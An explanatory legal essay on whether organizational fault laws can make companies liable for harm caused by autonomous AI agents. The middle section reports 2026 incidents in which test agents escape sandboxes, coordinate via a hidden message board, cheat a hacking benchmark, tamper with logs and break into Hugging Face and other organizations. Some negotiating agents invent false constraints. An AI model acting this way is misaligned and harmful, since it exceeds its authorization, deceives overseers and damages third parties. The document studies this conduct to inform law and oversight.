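# Organizational fault liability for harms caused by autonomous AI agents

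## How a company can be at fault when no individual is

Organizational fault is blame based on a company's deficient structures, procedures or culture rather than on one person's intent. Australia, Italy, the United Kingdom and other countries have written it into law, mainly to deal with bribery, fraud and other crimes that people commit to benefit the company they work for. Under these laws, a company with poor controls can be liable even if no director intended the crime or knew of it.

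Lawyers have begun to ask whether the same kind of law could cover harm from AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools and taking actions without approval of each one. The developer is the company that builds the system, and the deployer is the company that puts it to use; one company may be both. An AI agent may do damage that nobody at either company intended, and much of existing criminal law then does not apply because of how it treats companies generally.

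### The act and the guilty mind

Most serious crimes require both a prohibited act and a guilty mind, such as intention, knowledge, recklessness or dishonesty. A diner who takes someone else's coat by mistake is not a thief, because they had no guilty mind. Many lesser offences, such as breaches of trading or environmental rules, require only the act.

A company is a legal person, separate from its owners and staff, and a prosecutor can charge it with a crime. But it has no mind of its own. The Law Commission's *Corporate Criminal Liability*, the review that informed English reforms in 2023, reduces this difficulty to whose state of mind counts as the company's. A rule of attribution settles this by treating someone's act or state of mind as the company's own.

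In a shop with one owner, it is obvious who is at fault. In a large organization, one employee makes a payment, a second approves the invoice, a manager two levels up sets the sales target that made the payment tempting, and the board sees a quarterly total. There may be no one person who both acted and knew enough to be guilty. Sometimes no individual was even careless, because the company never gave anyone the job of preventing the harm.

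### Four ways to hold a company liable

Suppose a sales agent for a hospital-bed manufacturer slips £10,000 to the purchasing manager of a private hospital group to win a contract, and the manufacturer's directors know nothing about it. The agent is guilty of bribery. Whether the manufacturer is guilty of anything depends on which of four models of corporate liability applies.

United States law usually holds a company guilty of a crime that an employee or agent committed in the course of the job and meant to benefit the company. This doctrine is called respondeat superior ("let the master answer"). If a manufacturer's sales agent pays a bribe to benefit the company, the agent's intent counts as the manufacturer's, even if the staff handbook bans bribes. In *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court accepted that Congress could make companies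 criminally liable in this way. It reasoned from civil law, where a company already had to pay for wrongs that its agents did within the scope of their employment, even against express orders. The Law Commission declined to recommend the doctrine for England, citing American criticism of it and a lack of support among the people it consulted.

English law, by contrast, started with the identification doctrine, which the House of Lords laid down in a 1971 case about the supermarket chain Tesco. Under this doctrine, a company commits a crime of intent only if someone who represents its "directing mind and will", normally a director, had the guilty mind. In a 2018 case against the bank Barclays, the courts read the test so narrowly that even a managing director and a finance director acting together might not meet it if they lacked authority for the deal in question. According to the Crown Prosecution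 Service's *Corporate Prosecutions*, the guidance that English prosecutors follow, such a person needs full discretion to act independently of the board in the relevant function. A sales agent has far less discretion than this, so the bed manufacturer is not guilty of bribery. The doctrine also favours large companies, because their directors tend to be further from the misconduct.

Parliament has since widened the rule twice. From December 2023 a company was guilty of certain economic crimes if a senior manager committed them. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, replaced that provision with one that covers every criminal offence. A senior manager is an individual who plays a significant role in deciding how to run the whole or a substantial part of the organization's activities, or in running them. The manager must have acted within the actual or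 apparent scope of their authority. If the manufacturer's head of sales told the agent to pay the bribe, the manufacturer would very probably be guilty too. Hargreaves (2026) points out in *Section 250* that having reasonable compliance procedures is not a defence. If the agent acted alone, the prosecutor cannot rely on section 250. The older doctrine remains available as a parallel route, as the law firm Dechert notes in *Beyond the Directing Mind*.

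Strict liability requires no guilty mind, and the defendant is liable for the harm it caused however careful it was. English courts readily convict companies of strict liability offences that their employees commit at work, including some road traffic offences. Bribery is not a strict liability offence, but a legislature could create one that applied whenever anybody paid a bribe on a company's behalf. The bed manufacturer would then be guilty even if it had vetted the agent and audited every payment. Respondeat superior can be almost as harsh on a careful employer, but it requires a guilty agent.

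Under the organizational fault model, the manufacturer's liability depends on its own conduct before the bribe. It is liable if, for example, it failed to check the agent's background, let the agent draw cash without a second signature, or left a complaint about an earlier deal unanswered. If its controls were sound, it is not liable, even though the bribe took place. Of the four models, this is the only one in which a company's precautions generally decide whether it is liable.

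The closest English example is section 7 of the *Bribery Act 2010*. A company commits an offence if a person associated with it pays a bribe to win business for it, unless the company proves it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. An associated person is anyone who performs services for the company in any capacity, so the sales agent qualifies. The manufacturer that was innocent of bribery under the identification doctrine may therefore be guilty of failing to prevent it. Lawyers call this a failure-to-prevent offence.

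There is some dispute over how to classify the failure-to-prevent offence. The Crown Prosecution Service describes the liability as strict unless the company makes out its defence, since the prosecutor need not prove that management was at fault. Giuseppe Di Vetta and Irene Pietropaoli, in *The Future of Corporate Liability*, a commentary from the British comparative law institute BIICL, consider the model close to organizational fault but simpler. Full organizational fault, they argue, requires a causal link between the company's bad organization and the harm, whereas a failure-to-prevent offence requires only that the company lacked adequate safeguards against that category of harm. This matters in practice because it can be very hard to show that an extra approval step would have stopped a determined briber. The two can still be treated together because the defence makes the quality of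 the company's organization the deciding issue.

### Criminal, administrative and civil liability

A legislature that has chosen one of these models must also choose the kind of proceedings. Criminal liability exists to condemn, and a court that convicts a company publicly declares that it did wrong. The penalty is usually a fine, since a company cannot be imprisoned, but conviction can also bar it from bidding for public contracts. The Law Commission counted more than 5,000 convictions of companies and other organizations in the year to September 2020, many of them for regulatory breaches. It also saw value in letting courts order any convicted organization to publicize its conviction.

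Administrative liability aims to keep companies within the rules. A regulator or other public authority imposes a penalty that carries less stigma than a criminal conviction. Germany relies on this approach, and its authorities can fine a company whose leading managers committed offences or culpably failed to prevent offences by employees. The Law Commission put forward a similar option for fraud and suggested that administrative penalties might suit cases where the decision-makers had not acted deliberately or dishonestly. The Crown Prosecution Service objected that adding administrative penalties for conduct that is already a crime would make enforcement unwieldy.

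Civil liability is mainly meant to compensate. The injured party sues, and the damages normally depend on the size of the loss, not on how blameworthy the defendant was. In the example, a rival bidder or the hospital group itself might sue. One bribe can lead to all three kinds of proceedings, and their labels are not always reliable. Italy calls its corporate liability administrative, but Willkie's *The liability of companies* explains that a criminal court decides it in criminal proceedings.

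Whether companies should be subject to criminal law remains contested. Critics argue that a company cannot make moral judgments, and that a fine punishes shareholders, creditors and employees who did nothing wrong. In *Forms of Robot Liability*, the German criminal law scholar Thomas Weigend largely accepts this objection in theory. He argues that corporate criminal liability owes more to pragmatism about preventing crime than to consistent legal thinking, and that whether to adopt it is a policy choice. The objection is stronger when no individual in the company did wrong. Condemnation is then the hardest of the three purposes to justify, while control and compensation are still largely justified.

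### A short history of organizational fault

Australia adopted an early and ambitious version in its *Criminal Code Act 1995*. Under the Act, a company has the intention, knowledge or recklessness that an offence requires if it expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorized or permitted the offence. A prosecutor can prove this by showing that the company's culture encouraged or tolerated breaking the law in question, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. Culture here includes attitudes, policies, rules and practices, in the whole company or the relevant part of it.

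The legal scholar Eric Colvin argued in 1995 that a company with a bad enough culture can intend a crime that no person in it intended, because the fault can lie in the culture without being present in any individual. The Attorney-General's Department disagrees in its guide for practitioners, *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence*. It gives the example of a construction company that neglects safety, where a crane driver breaches safety standards and kills a fellow worker. The company could be guilty of manslaughter, which requires only negligence. But if poor culture could also supply an intention to kill, the same evidence would prove murder, and nothing would distinguish the two crimes. The Department concludes that a company can have a guilty mind only if some human agent had it too.

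According to the companion page, *12.4 Negligence*, an Australian company can be negligent when its conduct is negligent "viewed as a whole", even if no single employee was. On the official reading, however, it cannot intend a crime unless an individual did. The Law Commission reached a similar view on negligence for England, though it rejected corporate culture as the basis for reforming corporate crime in general.

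Italy followed in 2001 with Legislative Decree 231, which broke with the Roman maxim, long followed in Italy, that a company cannot commit a crime. Under the decree, a company is liable for certain crimes that its directors or employees commit in its interest or for its benefit, if it failed to supervise them or to take suitable preventive measures. The International Bar Association's *Corporate liabilities under Italian law* calls this failure "organisational fault". The decree gives companies a reason to adopt an organizational model, a written system of risk assessment, controls and supervision, and to apply it in practice. Italian legislators have since lengthened the list of crimes considerably.

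Britain's *Bribery Act 2010* made it an offence for a company to fail to prevent bribery, and Parliament reused the pattern in 2017 for the facilitation of tax evasion. In a lecture that year, *A New Generation of Omissions Offences?*, Andrew Ashworth described these laws as a new layer of criminal responsibility because they punish a company for not stopping somebody else's crime. There is a general reluctance in English criminal law to punish omissions, partly because people may ordinarily put their own affairs first. Ashworth accepts that punishing omissions can be justified where someone has taken up a particular role or trade. The Law Commission said legislators should create a failure-to-prevent offence only where there is good reason to expect companies to have prevention procedures, and never merely because complicity is hard to prove. It rejected a general offence of failing to prevent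 crime and put forward a narrower one for fraud.

Parliament enacted the fraud offence in section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, and it came into force on 1 September 2025. It applies to large organizations, meaning those that meet at least two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, a balance sheet above £18 million, and more than 250 employees. The Law Commission's options also included an offence of failing to prevent computer misuse, but the Commission thought a separate government review of hacking law was the better place to consider it.

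### When the wrongdoer is software

The sales agent in this example could instead be an AI agent. The bed manufacturer instructs it to win hospital contracts and gives it access to email and a payment account. It sends £10,000 to the purchasing manager, and the manufacturer wins the order. Nobody at the manufacturer asked for the payment or knew about it. This raises the question of whether a legal model built for human wrongdoing inside firms still works. The question is no longer hypothetical, because AI agents broke into other organizations' computer systems in 2026.

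Respondeat superior and the identification doctrine both transfer a guilty mind from a person to a company, but when an AI agent causes the harm, there may be no guilty mind to transfer. Strict liability avoids this problem, but only because it disregards how careful the manufacturer was. It still makes sense to ask how the company was organized, because someone gave the software access to the money, and someone could have set a spending limit or reviewed the payments. However, lawmakers wrote most organizational fault laws with a human offender in mind.

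Weigend gives two reasons why often no individual can be blamed when an AI system causes harm. Many people in different companies contribute to the system, so the source of a malfunction is hard to find. A system that learns from experience may also act in ways that nobody could have predicted and nobody can fully explain afterwards. He rejects punishing the machine, because today's systems cannot make free decisions or connect a penalty with something they did. He also objects to attributing the machine's act to the company as if it were an employee's crime, because the act lacks blameworthy human decision-making. He considers defective organization a more promising ground for liability, because a company that uses a system without making sure it operates properly has failed at something within its control. He adds that without such liability, companies might replace employees with machines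 partly to escape the law.

He would nonetheless confine criminal liability to companies that control the system, benefit from it, and could have avoided the harm with proper diligence. He fears that anything stricter would discourage useful technology. Weigend wants proof that the company's human agents were at least negligent, yet he reserves the special rule for cases in which nobody can trace the malfunction to a particular human source. These two conditions are compatible if negligence can belong to the company as a whole, as Australian law already allows. If a court must instead find one negligent engineer or manager, the special rule will fail in many of the cases it was meant for.

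## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents and the limits of existing law

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not told them to do this and didn't work out what had happened until a week after the break-in ended. Anthropic, Meta and Google have since disclosed break-ins by their own agents. Hacking another company is a felony when a human does it, but it is unclear whether the law treats an AI agent as an extension of the company that runs it, according to Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026).

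### From an impossible task to a break-in

The trouble began during training on 8 May, when OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet that relied on online files, but OpenAI had blocked its internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agent tried to get online through an internal server that supplied software packages. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found the notes and added their own, and the server became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had set up. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet.

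In June, agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test to measure the models' full ability. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up on these 198, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board were among them. On 26 June the agents gained administrator rights over the package server, and on 4 July their activity brought it down. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

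The next day agents got back online through a different flaw. They searched for ExploitGym solutions that Hugging Face might be hosting, and found 14 login credentials for Hugging Face user accounts exposed on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they used these with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production server workers and download four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part.

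The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains that most of the agents already had the right answers, which they had got by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents found an answer, but some had read online that it would, so they kept looking for material that would get them past such a check.

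OpenAI let three outside researchers work at its offices for a total of six days. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within four hours the agents had a way of cheating that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it, and some tried to tamper with logs. The attack grew out of this cheating. OpenAI could redact the report, but the researchers stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

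### Failures of organization

People at OpenAI saw parts of the problem well before the break-in. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into the wider network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped, and it continued until the server failed a week later. On 5 July responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the server. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or understand why the messages mattered.

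It is hard to single out one culpable person. In May, the team saw odd behaviour in a training experiment. In June, the on-call staff made a judgement about an internal server, and in July the leaders did not have the earlier findings. OpenAI lacked a working rule requiring staff to report any sign of an agent getting online to someone with the power to stop the tests, and to keep the tests off until somebody had explained it. The company has since promised to centralize its incident response, and concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

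OpenAI also used weaker safeguards in its own laboratory than in its products. In experiments after the incident, the standard instructions and software that surround its commercial models cut their tendency to compromise outside systems by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions, which OpenAI recommends to customers, would have flagged most of the dangerous steps. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the filters that block hacking, since it could not measure how well a model hacks if the model refused to do so. But this left the company depending heavily on the isolation of the test environment, and many of the agents shared one set of credentials for the server that turned out to be the weak point. In a letter to the company, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and colleagues from other states complained that OpenAI never confirmed that the environment was isolated.

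OpenAI responds that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws, in what it calls an outlier scenario with several unlikely causes. This argument has some merit for the first escape but much less for the second, because by 7 July the company knew that agents in this same test had taken control of an internal server, and it restarted the test after two days of repairs.

OpenAI and California also disagree about how OpenAI found out. Hugging Face announced a break-in to its systems on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and that investigators then found stolen Hugging Face credentials and made the connection on 20 July. California alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that, by OpenAI's own account, the company became aware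 of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. The difference matters for judging OpenAI's monitoring, but in both versions no alarm stopped the agents while they were inside Hugging Face.

### The other incidents

The Hugging Face affair led Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to review its own test runs, where it found three break-ins it had not noticed at the time. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026), an article by a former lawyer who now researches AI liability, attributes them to Anthropic's failure to seal the test environments "due to a misunderstanding". *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law firm alert, adds that the agents had reached the production systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. If the environments were unsealed, the agents needed no ingenious way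 out, so this case is in some ways a clearer example of bad organization than OpenAI's.

Meta made a similar disclosure in August. The programmer mortoray (2026) reports in *Why aren't AI companies being charged for hacking?* that by October, Google's agents had broken into three companies that Google had not named, and an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government health services website. California's complaint also refers to attacks by OpenAI agents on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information.

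The total is probably higher. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The incidents may not all have involved break-ins at other companies, so these figures are not a count of victims.

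Outsiders know about most of this because the companies chose to publish it. Slabe cites Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who reviewed the new state AI laws in July and concluded that arguably none required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in.

### Why hacking law is hard to apply

The main federal hacking law in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its best-known offence covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information from it. Agents got into Hugging Face's computers without permission and took data, but it is unclear whose intention the word "intentionally" would refer to.

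An AI agent is not a legal person, so a prosecutor cannot charge it, even when the record looks incriminating. During the attack, one agent reasoned, "This is arguably unauthorized", then noted that the goal was still a solution. If a human hacker had written those words in an email, they would be strong evidence of a guilty mind.

A prosecutor can charge OpenAI, but under respondeat superior the company is guilty only if an employee is. If an OpenAI engineer had broken into Hugging Face to get better test results, the company would probably be guilty along with the engineer. An AI agent is not an employee, and nobody has produced evidence that any employee wanted the break-in. The victim can sue under the Act but must still prove a violation.

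English law has the same problem. Under the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits the hacking offence only if they know that the access is unauthorized. The 2026 rule on senior managers applies only if a senior manager committed the offence with that knowledge.

A prosecutor might try to assemble the company's state of mind from several people. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to combine what different bank employees knew. Under this approach, OpenAI as a company knew by 5 July that its agents had been online without permission, were moving through its network and had seized control of a server. The case would be serious if knowledge of an escape were enough, but knowing that agents have escaped before is different from intending them to enter Hugging Face. American courts have been much more reluctant to combine different employees'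 states of mind to establish a company's intention.

### Can design choices show intent?

The opposing view, held by mortoray, is that the companies intended what happened, or something close enough. He argues that a language model's output is imprecise but not wholly unpredictable, because its developer chooses the training material, decides which behaviour to reward, and determines what tools and internet access it has. The companies also advertised that they were building models for security work, which includes finding ways to break into systems. He adds that intent carries over from one target to another, so someone who tries to hack one computer and ends up in a different one is still a hacker.

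OpenAI's findings support part of this argument. In one training task, an agent broke into the part of the system that held a hidden program, copied the program and handed it in as its own work. The training process rewarded this, which made such behaviour more likely. Over the whole training run, agents increasingly probed systems that were out of bounds. The company's training therefore helped to cause the behaviour. However, OpenAI discovered these patterns when it reviewed the records after the break-in, so they do not show that anybody at the company knew at the time that the training was producing agents prone to hacking.

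The argument about transferred intent is weaker. OpenAI told its agents to attack test targets that it was entitled to attack, so the instruction involved no unlawful intent that could transfer to Hugging Face.

In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program designed to spread from computer to computer, and it crashed far more of them than he had expected. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld his conviction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, holding that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorized access but not the damage. A developer that deliberately sends an agent into other people's computers without authorization therefore cannot defend itself by saying that the agent went further than planned. OpenAI's case differs because the company wanted its agents to stay in the test environment.

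Recklessness, or consciously taking an unjustified risk, fits the facts better. The decision not to stop the run on 27 June and the restart on 7 July are the best evidence of it, much better than general choices about training data. But the *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* punishes recklessly causing damage only when the damage follows an intentional break-in, so recklessly risking a break-in is not a crime under the Act.

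Foreseeability matters more in negligence law. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that a defendant must be able to foresee the kind of harm, not the precise way it comes about. Agents have now publicly exceeded their instructions often enough that any company using them should expect it to happen again. On this view, an agent's unpredictability is part of the risk, so a company cannot use it as an excuse. The argument is persuasive, and each published incident strengthens it. But it establishes that a company should have taken more care, which does not prove that the company intended to hack anyone.

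### Lawsuits and investigations

Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, did not sue. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI to publish the records of the agents' actions and make a commitment worth $100 million. The two companies then formed a partnership to repair the damage. Slabe considers this a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry, which is also a reason not to rely on victims to bring these cases.

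The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 29 September, alleging that it broke California's computer crime law. That law forbids anyone to access a computer "knowingly and without permission" or cause such access. To answer the objection that the agents did the hacking, the group relies on another state law, in force since January 2026. It bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The group wants the court to prevent further hacking. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

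The new law rules out one defense, but the plaintiff must still prove the rest of its case, including that OpenAI acted knowingly. This is presumably why the group emphasizes the events before July. It claims that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The law also applies to claims by plaintiffs who have suffered harm, so it offers little help to a criminal prosecutor.

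State governments have mostly turned to consumer protection law. In early August the attorneys general of 15 states, led by Iowa, demanded information from OpenAI. According to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*, they also told the company not to punish whistleblowers, and OpenAI replied that it took their questions seriously. On 24 August Alabama announced a subpoena over what its attorney general called a complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards.

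California has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued on 16 November. The state alleges public nuisance and unfair competition, which in California covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. It does not need to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the break-in. It argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It blames an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies while assuring the public that its tests were strictly controlled.

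California is in effect alleging organizational fault. Its allegations about culture could be made under Australia's criminal code, and the evidence would be the same: who knew what, which policies existed and whether anyone followed them. But California's case is civil, so even a complete win for the state would not be a criminal conviction. The state wants court orders to stop the practices, repayment of any money OpenAI obtained improperly and the surrender of profits. It also asks for civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted only the 80 or so losses of control, the penalties would total about $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The court might well count differently, for example by misleading statements or by customers misled, but the orders are likely to matter more than the penalties.

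OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI", as quoted in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). The disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google give this objection some merit, but it is not a defence. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstruction, alleging that the company answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is right, even a state with subpoena powers may struggle to find out how an AI company organized its tests.

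In Europe, the question is whether the companies met their duties under the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to be transparent and reduce risks. The European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, after it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission says only that it is assessing the replies. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*), which is much higher than California's penalties.

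Such a case doesn't require proof of an intention to hack either, but the AI Act exempts research, and the break-ins happened during internal tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment, though legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers them. The exemption looks easiest to claim for OpenAI's research model, which the company never meant to release, and may be harder to claim for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also on sale. If the exemption covers both models, European regulators would have the least power over the laboratories where companies run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards.

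Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require transparency reports, incident reporting and independent audits. Slabe welcomes the bill but objects that reporting rules cannot mark conduct as wrongful. He proposes a new corporate offence that would not depend on a human offender.

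## What starts a case: replacing the human offender

Slabe's proposed offence with no human offender would be a real departure from most organizational fault laws, which begin with a human crime. Under these laws, a court looks at how the company was organized only after the prosecutor has shown that a person committed a listed offence, such as bribery or fraud, called the predicate offence. If an AI agent caused the harm and no human committed such an offence, the case ends before the court examines the company's controls, however poor.

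### Fraud by an associated person

Section 199 of the UK's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* makes it an offence for a company to fail to prevent fraud. The prosecutor must prove that a person associated with the company committed a fraud offence and intended it to benefit the company or one of its clients. The company's prevention procedures matter only after the prosecutor has proved both.

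Employees, agents and subsidiaries count as associated persons when they act in that role. So does anyone else who performs services for the company or on its behalf, with or without a contract. This covers a freelance salesman but not an AI system, because a "person" in British statutes is a human being or an organization. An "agent" in the Act is a person with authority to act for the company, typically by making contracts, so an "AI agent" is not an agent in this sense.

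A prosecutor might try to treat the developer of the AI agent as the associated person. Home Office guidance on the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* makes this difficult, because supplying goods, or providing services to the company as an outside accountant does, does not count as performing services under the offence. A developer that only licenses an AI agent to a customer is therefore probably not associated with that customer. A developer that runs the agent and negotiates on the customer's behalf might be. But the prosecutor would still have to prove that the developer committed fraud, which requires finding a dishonest human there.

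Most of the listed frauds require dishonesty. The prosecutor does not have to charge the associated person, but if that person has not been charged, the guidance requires proof to the criminal standard that they committed the fraud. Suppose the bed manufacturer's AI agent falsely tells a hospital that a rival has stopped making spare parts, and the manufacturer wins the contract. A human sales representative who made that claim knowing it was false would probably be guilty of fraud. With an AI agent, the prosecutor can produce the exact message but cannot identify anyone who was dishonest.

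In *The Phantom Agent*, the legal scholars Gervais and Nay describe 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence between two AI agents. The agents made up budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions, though nobody had told them to bluff.

The benefit requirement is easier to satisfy, at least for humans. The company need not gain anything, and helping it need not be the main motive. A salesperson who misleads customers to earn commission also intends to benefit the employer, because the commission depends on the sale. An AI agent that pursues a sales target behaves much like that salesperson, but the Act concerns what a person intended.

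Section 199 would not cover the Hugging Face break-in even if an engineer had carried it out on purpose, because hacking is not on the list of frauds. Ministers can add offences to the list by regulation, but only offences of dishonesty, offences similar to the main ones already listed, and certain money laundering offences. The basic hacking offence in English law does not require dishonesty, so adding it would probably take a new Act of Parliament.

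### Italy's unidentified offender

Italian Decree 231 covers more crimes, including unauthorized access to computer systems. Article 5 limits the possible offenders to senior people and those under their direction, who must have acted in the company's interest or to its advantage. Italian compliance lawyers have mostly fitted AI into this scheme as a tool that a human offender uses. Costa's *L'impatto dell'Intelligenza Artificiale sui Modelli 231 e sui sistemi di compliance aziendale* warns companies that their staff could use AI to break into computers, launder money or deceive customers, and advises them to update their organizational models.

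Article 8 looks more promising for AI agents. It makes a company liable even if nobody has identified the offender, the offender lacks criminal capacity, or the offence has lapsed, for example because too much time has passed. Giappichelli's *D.Lgs. 8 giugno 2001, n. 231*, a later commentary on the decree, explains that large companies can be so complex and opaque that investigators cannot establish who did what. It describes the unidentified offender as typical of corporate crime, and article 8 as essential to making the decree effective.

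Suppose somebody in the bed manufacturer's sales office paid the £10,000 bribe in cash. The evidence proves that it was one of the four people with a key to the safe, but not which one. A court can be sure that a crime took place, and article 8 allows the case against the company to continue. Now suppose the AI agent made the payment. The logs show which system paid, when it paid and that no human asked it to. The investigators know exactly what happened, and none of the people involved committed bribery. Article 8 removes the need to name the offender, but the prosecutor must still prove an offence, including the guilty mind.

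A prosecutor might instead argue that the AI agent is an offender who lacks criminal capacity. Italian law applies this category to people who cannot understand or control what they are doing, such as young children and some people with severe mental illness. The argument would probably fail, because Article 5 refers to persons who manage the company or work under its managers, and according to the commentary published by Giappichelli, the decree presupposes crimes by natural persons. The decree also incorporates the principle of legality, which Bartolucci (2017), in *L’art. 8 d.lgs. 231/2001 nel triangolo di Penrose*, considers a constitutional requirement for punishing companies. Under that principle, a court has little room to interpret "offender" as including software.

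Article 8 is contentious even when the offender is human. Its critics object that the rest of the decree depends on the offender's relationship to the company. If nobody knows who the offender was, a court may be unable to tell whether that person was senior or junior, or whether they deceived the company to get around its controls. By 2017 Bartolucci knew of only one final conviction under article 8, that of Citibank in a case that grew out of the collapse of the food company Parmalat.

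Italian lawyers also disagree about whether a company is still liable when a court lets the individual off because the offence was trivial. On one view that Gambardella (2024) sets out, there is then no predicate offence, so the company is not liable either. If a human crime can be too minor to support a case against the company, an Italian court is unlikely to accept a case with no human crime at all.

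Article 8 could still matter in an AI case if a human had a guilty mind. Italian law can treat someone as intending a result that they foresaw as possible and accepted. If staff at an AI company realized that their agents might well break into other companies' systems, accepted that outcome and let the test continue, one or more of them might be guilty of intentional hacking. The prosecutor would not have to show which. The known facts of the Hugging Face case do not show such acceptance. OpenAI made repairs before it restarted the tests on 7 July, which suggests that the staff wrongly believed the repairs would hold. That looks more like negligence than intent.

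### Triggers that depend less on an individual

Under the general rule in Article 102 of the Swiss Criminal Code, a crime committed in the course of a company's business counts as the company's own if poor organization makes it impossible to attribute the crime to a particular person. A second rule makes a company liable for a short list of serious offences, including bribery, money laundering and terrorist financing, if it failed to take all reasonable organizational measures to prevent them. This second rule applies whether or not any individual is also punishable.

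Both Swiss rules require a complete human offence, including its mental element, even though the second seems to make the human offender unnecessary. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court decided this in 2016, when it upheld the acquittal of PostFinance, the banking arm of the Swiss postal service. PostFinance had paid out 4.6 million francs in cash that turned out to be the proceeds of fraud. The prosecutors had not proved that anyone committed money laundering with the necessary intent, and poor controls could not make up for that. The general rule also fits AI agents badly because it penalizes companies whose disorder hides the culprit. An AI company with good logs may be able to show exactly what its agents did and that no culprit exists.

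In Germany, section 130 of the Administrative Offences Act punishes business owners who intentionally or negligently fail to take the supervisory measures needed to prevent breaches of the business's legal duties. The owner is liable only if someone then commits a breach that carries a criminal penalty or a fine, and proper supervision could have prevented that breach or made it much harder. Other provisions extend this duty to managers and allow the authorities to fine the company.

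Section 130 still requires human conduct at two levels. A manager must have failed to supervise, although the authorities need not always establish which manager. Someone lower down must also have committed a breach. On the usual view, that person need not be identifiable or blameworthy, but must at least have acted intentionally if the breach is a crime of intent. Section 130 would therefore work better for some AI harms than for others. If an AI agent running a factory exceeds an emissions limit, the breach may not depend on anybody's intention, but the lack of intention is a serious obstacle if the agent hacks a competitor.

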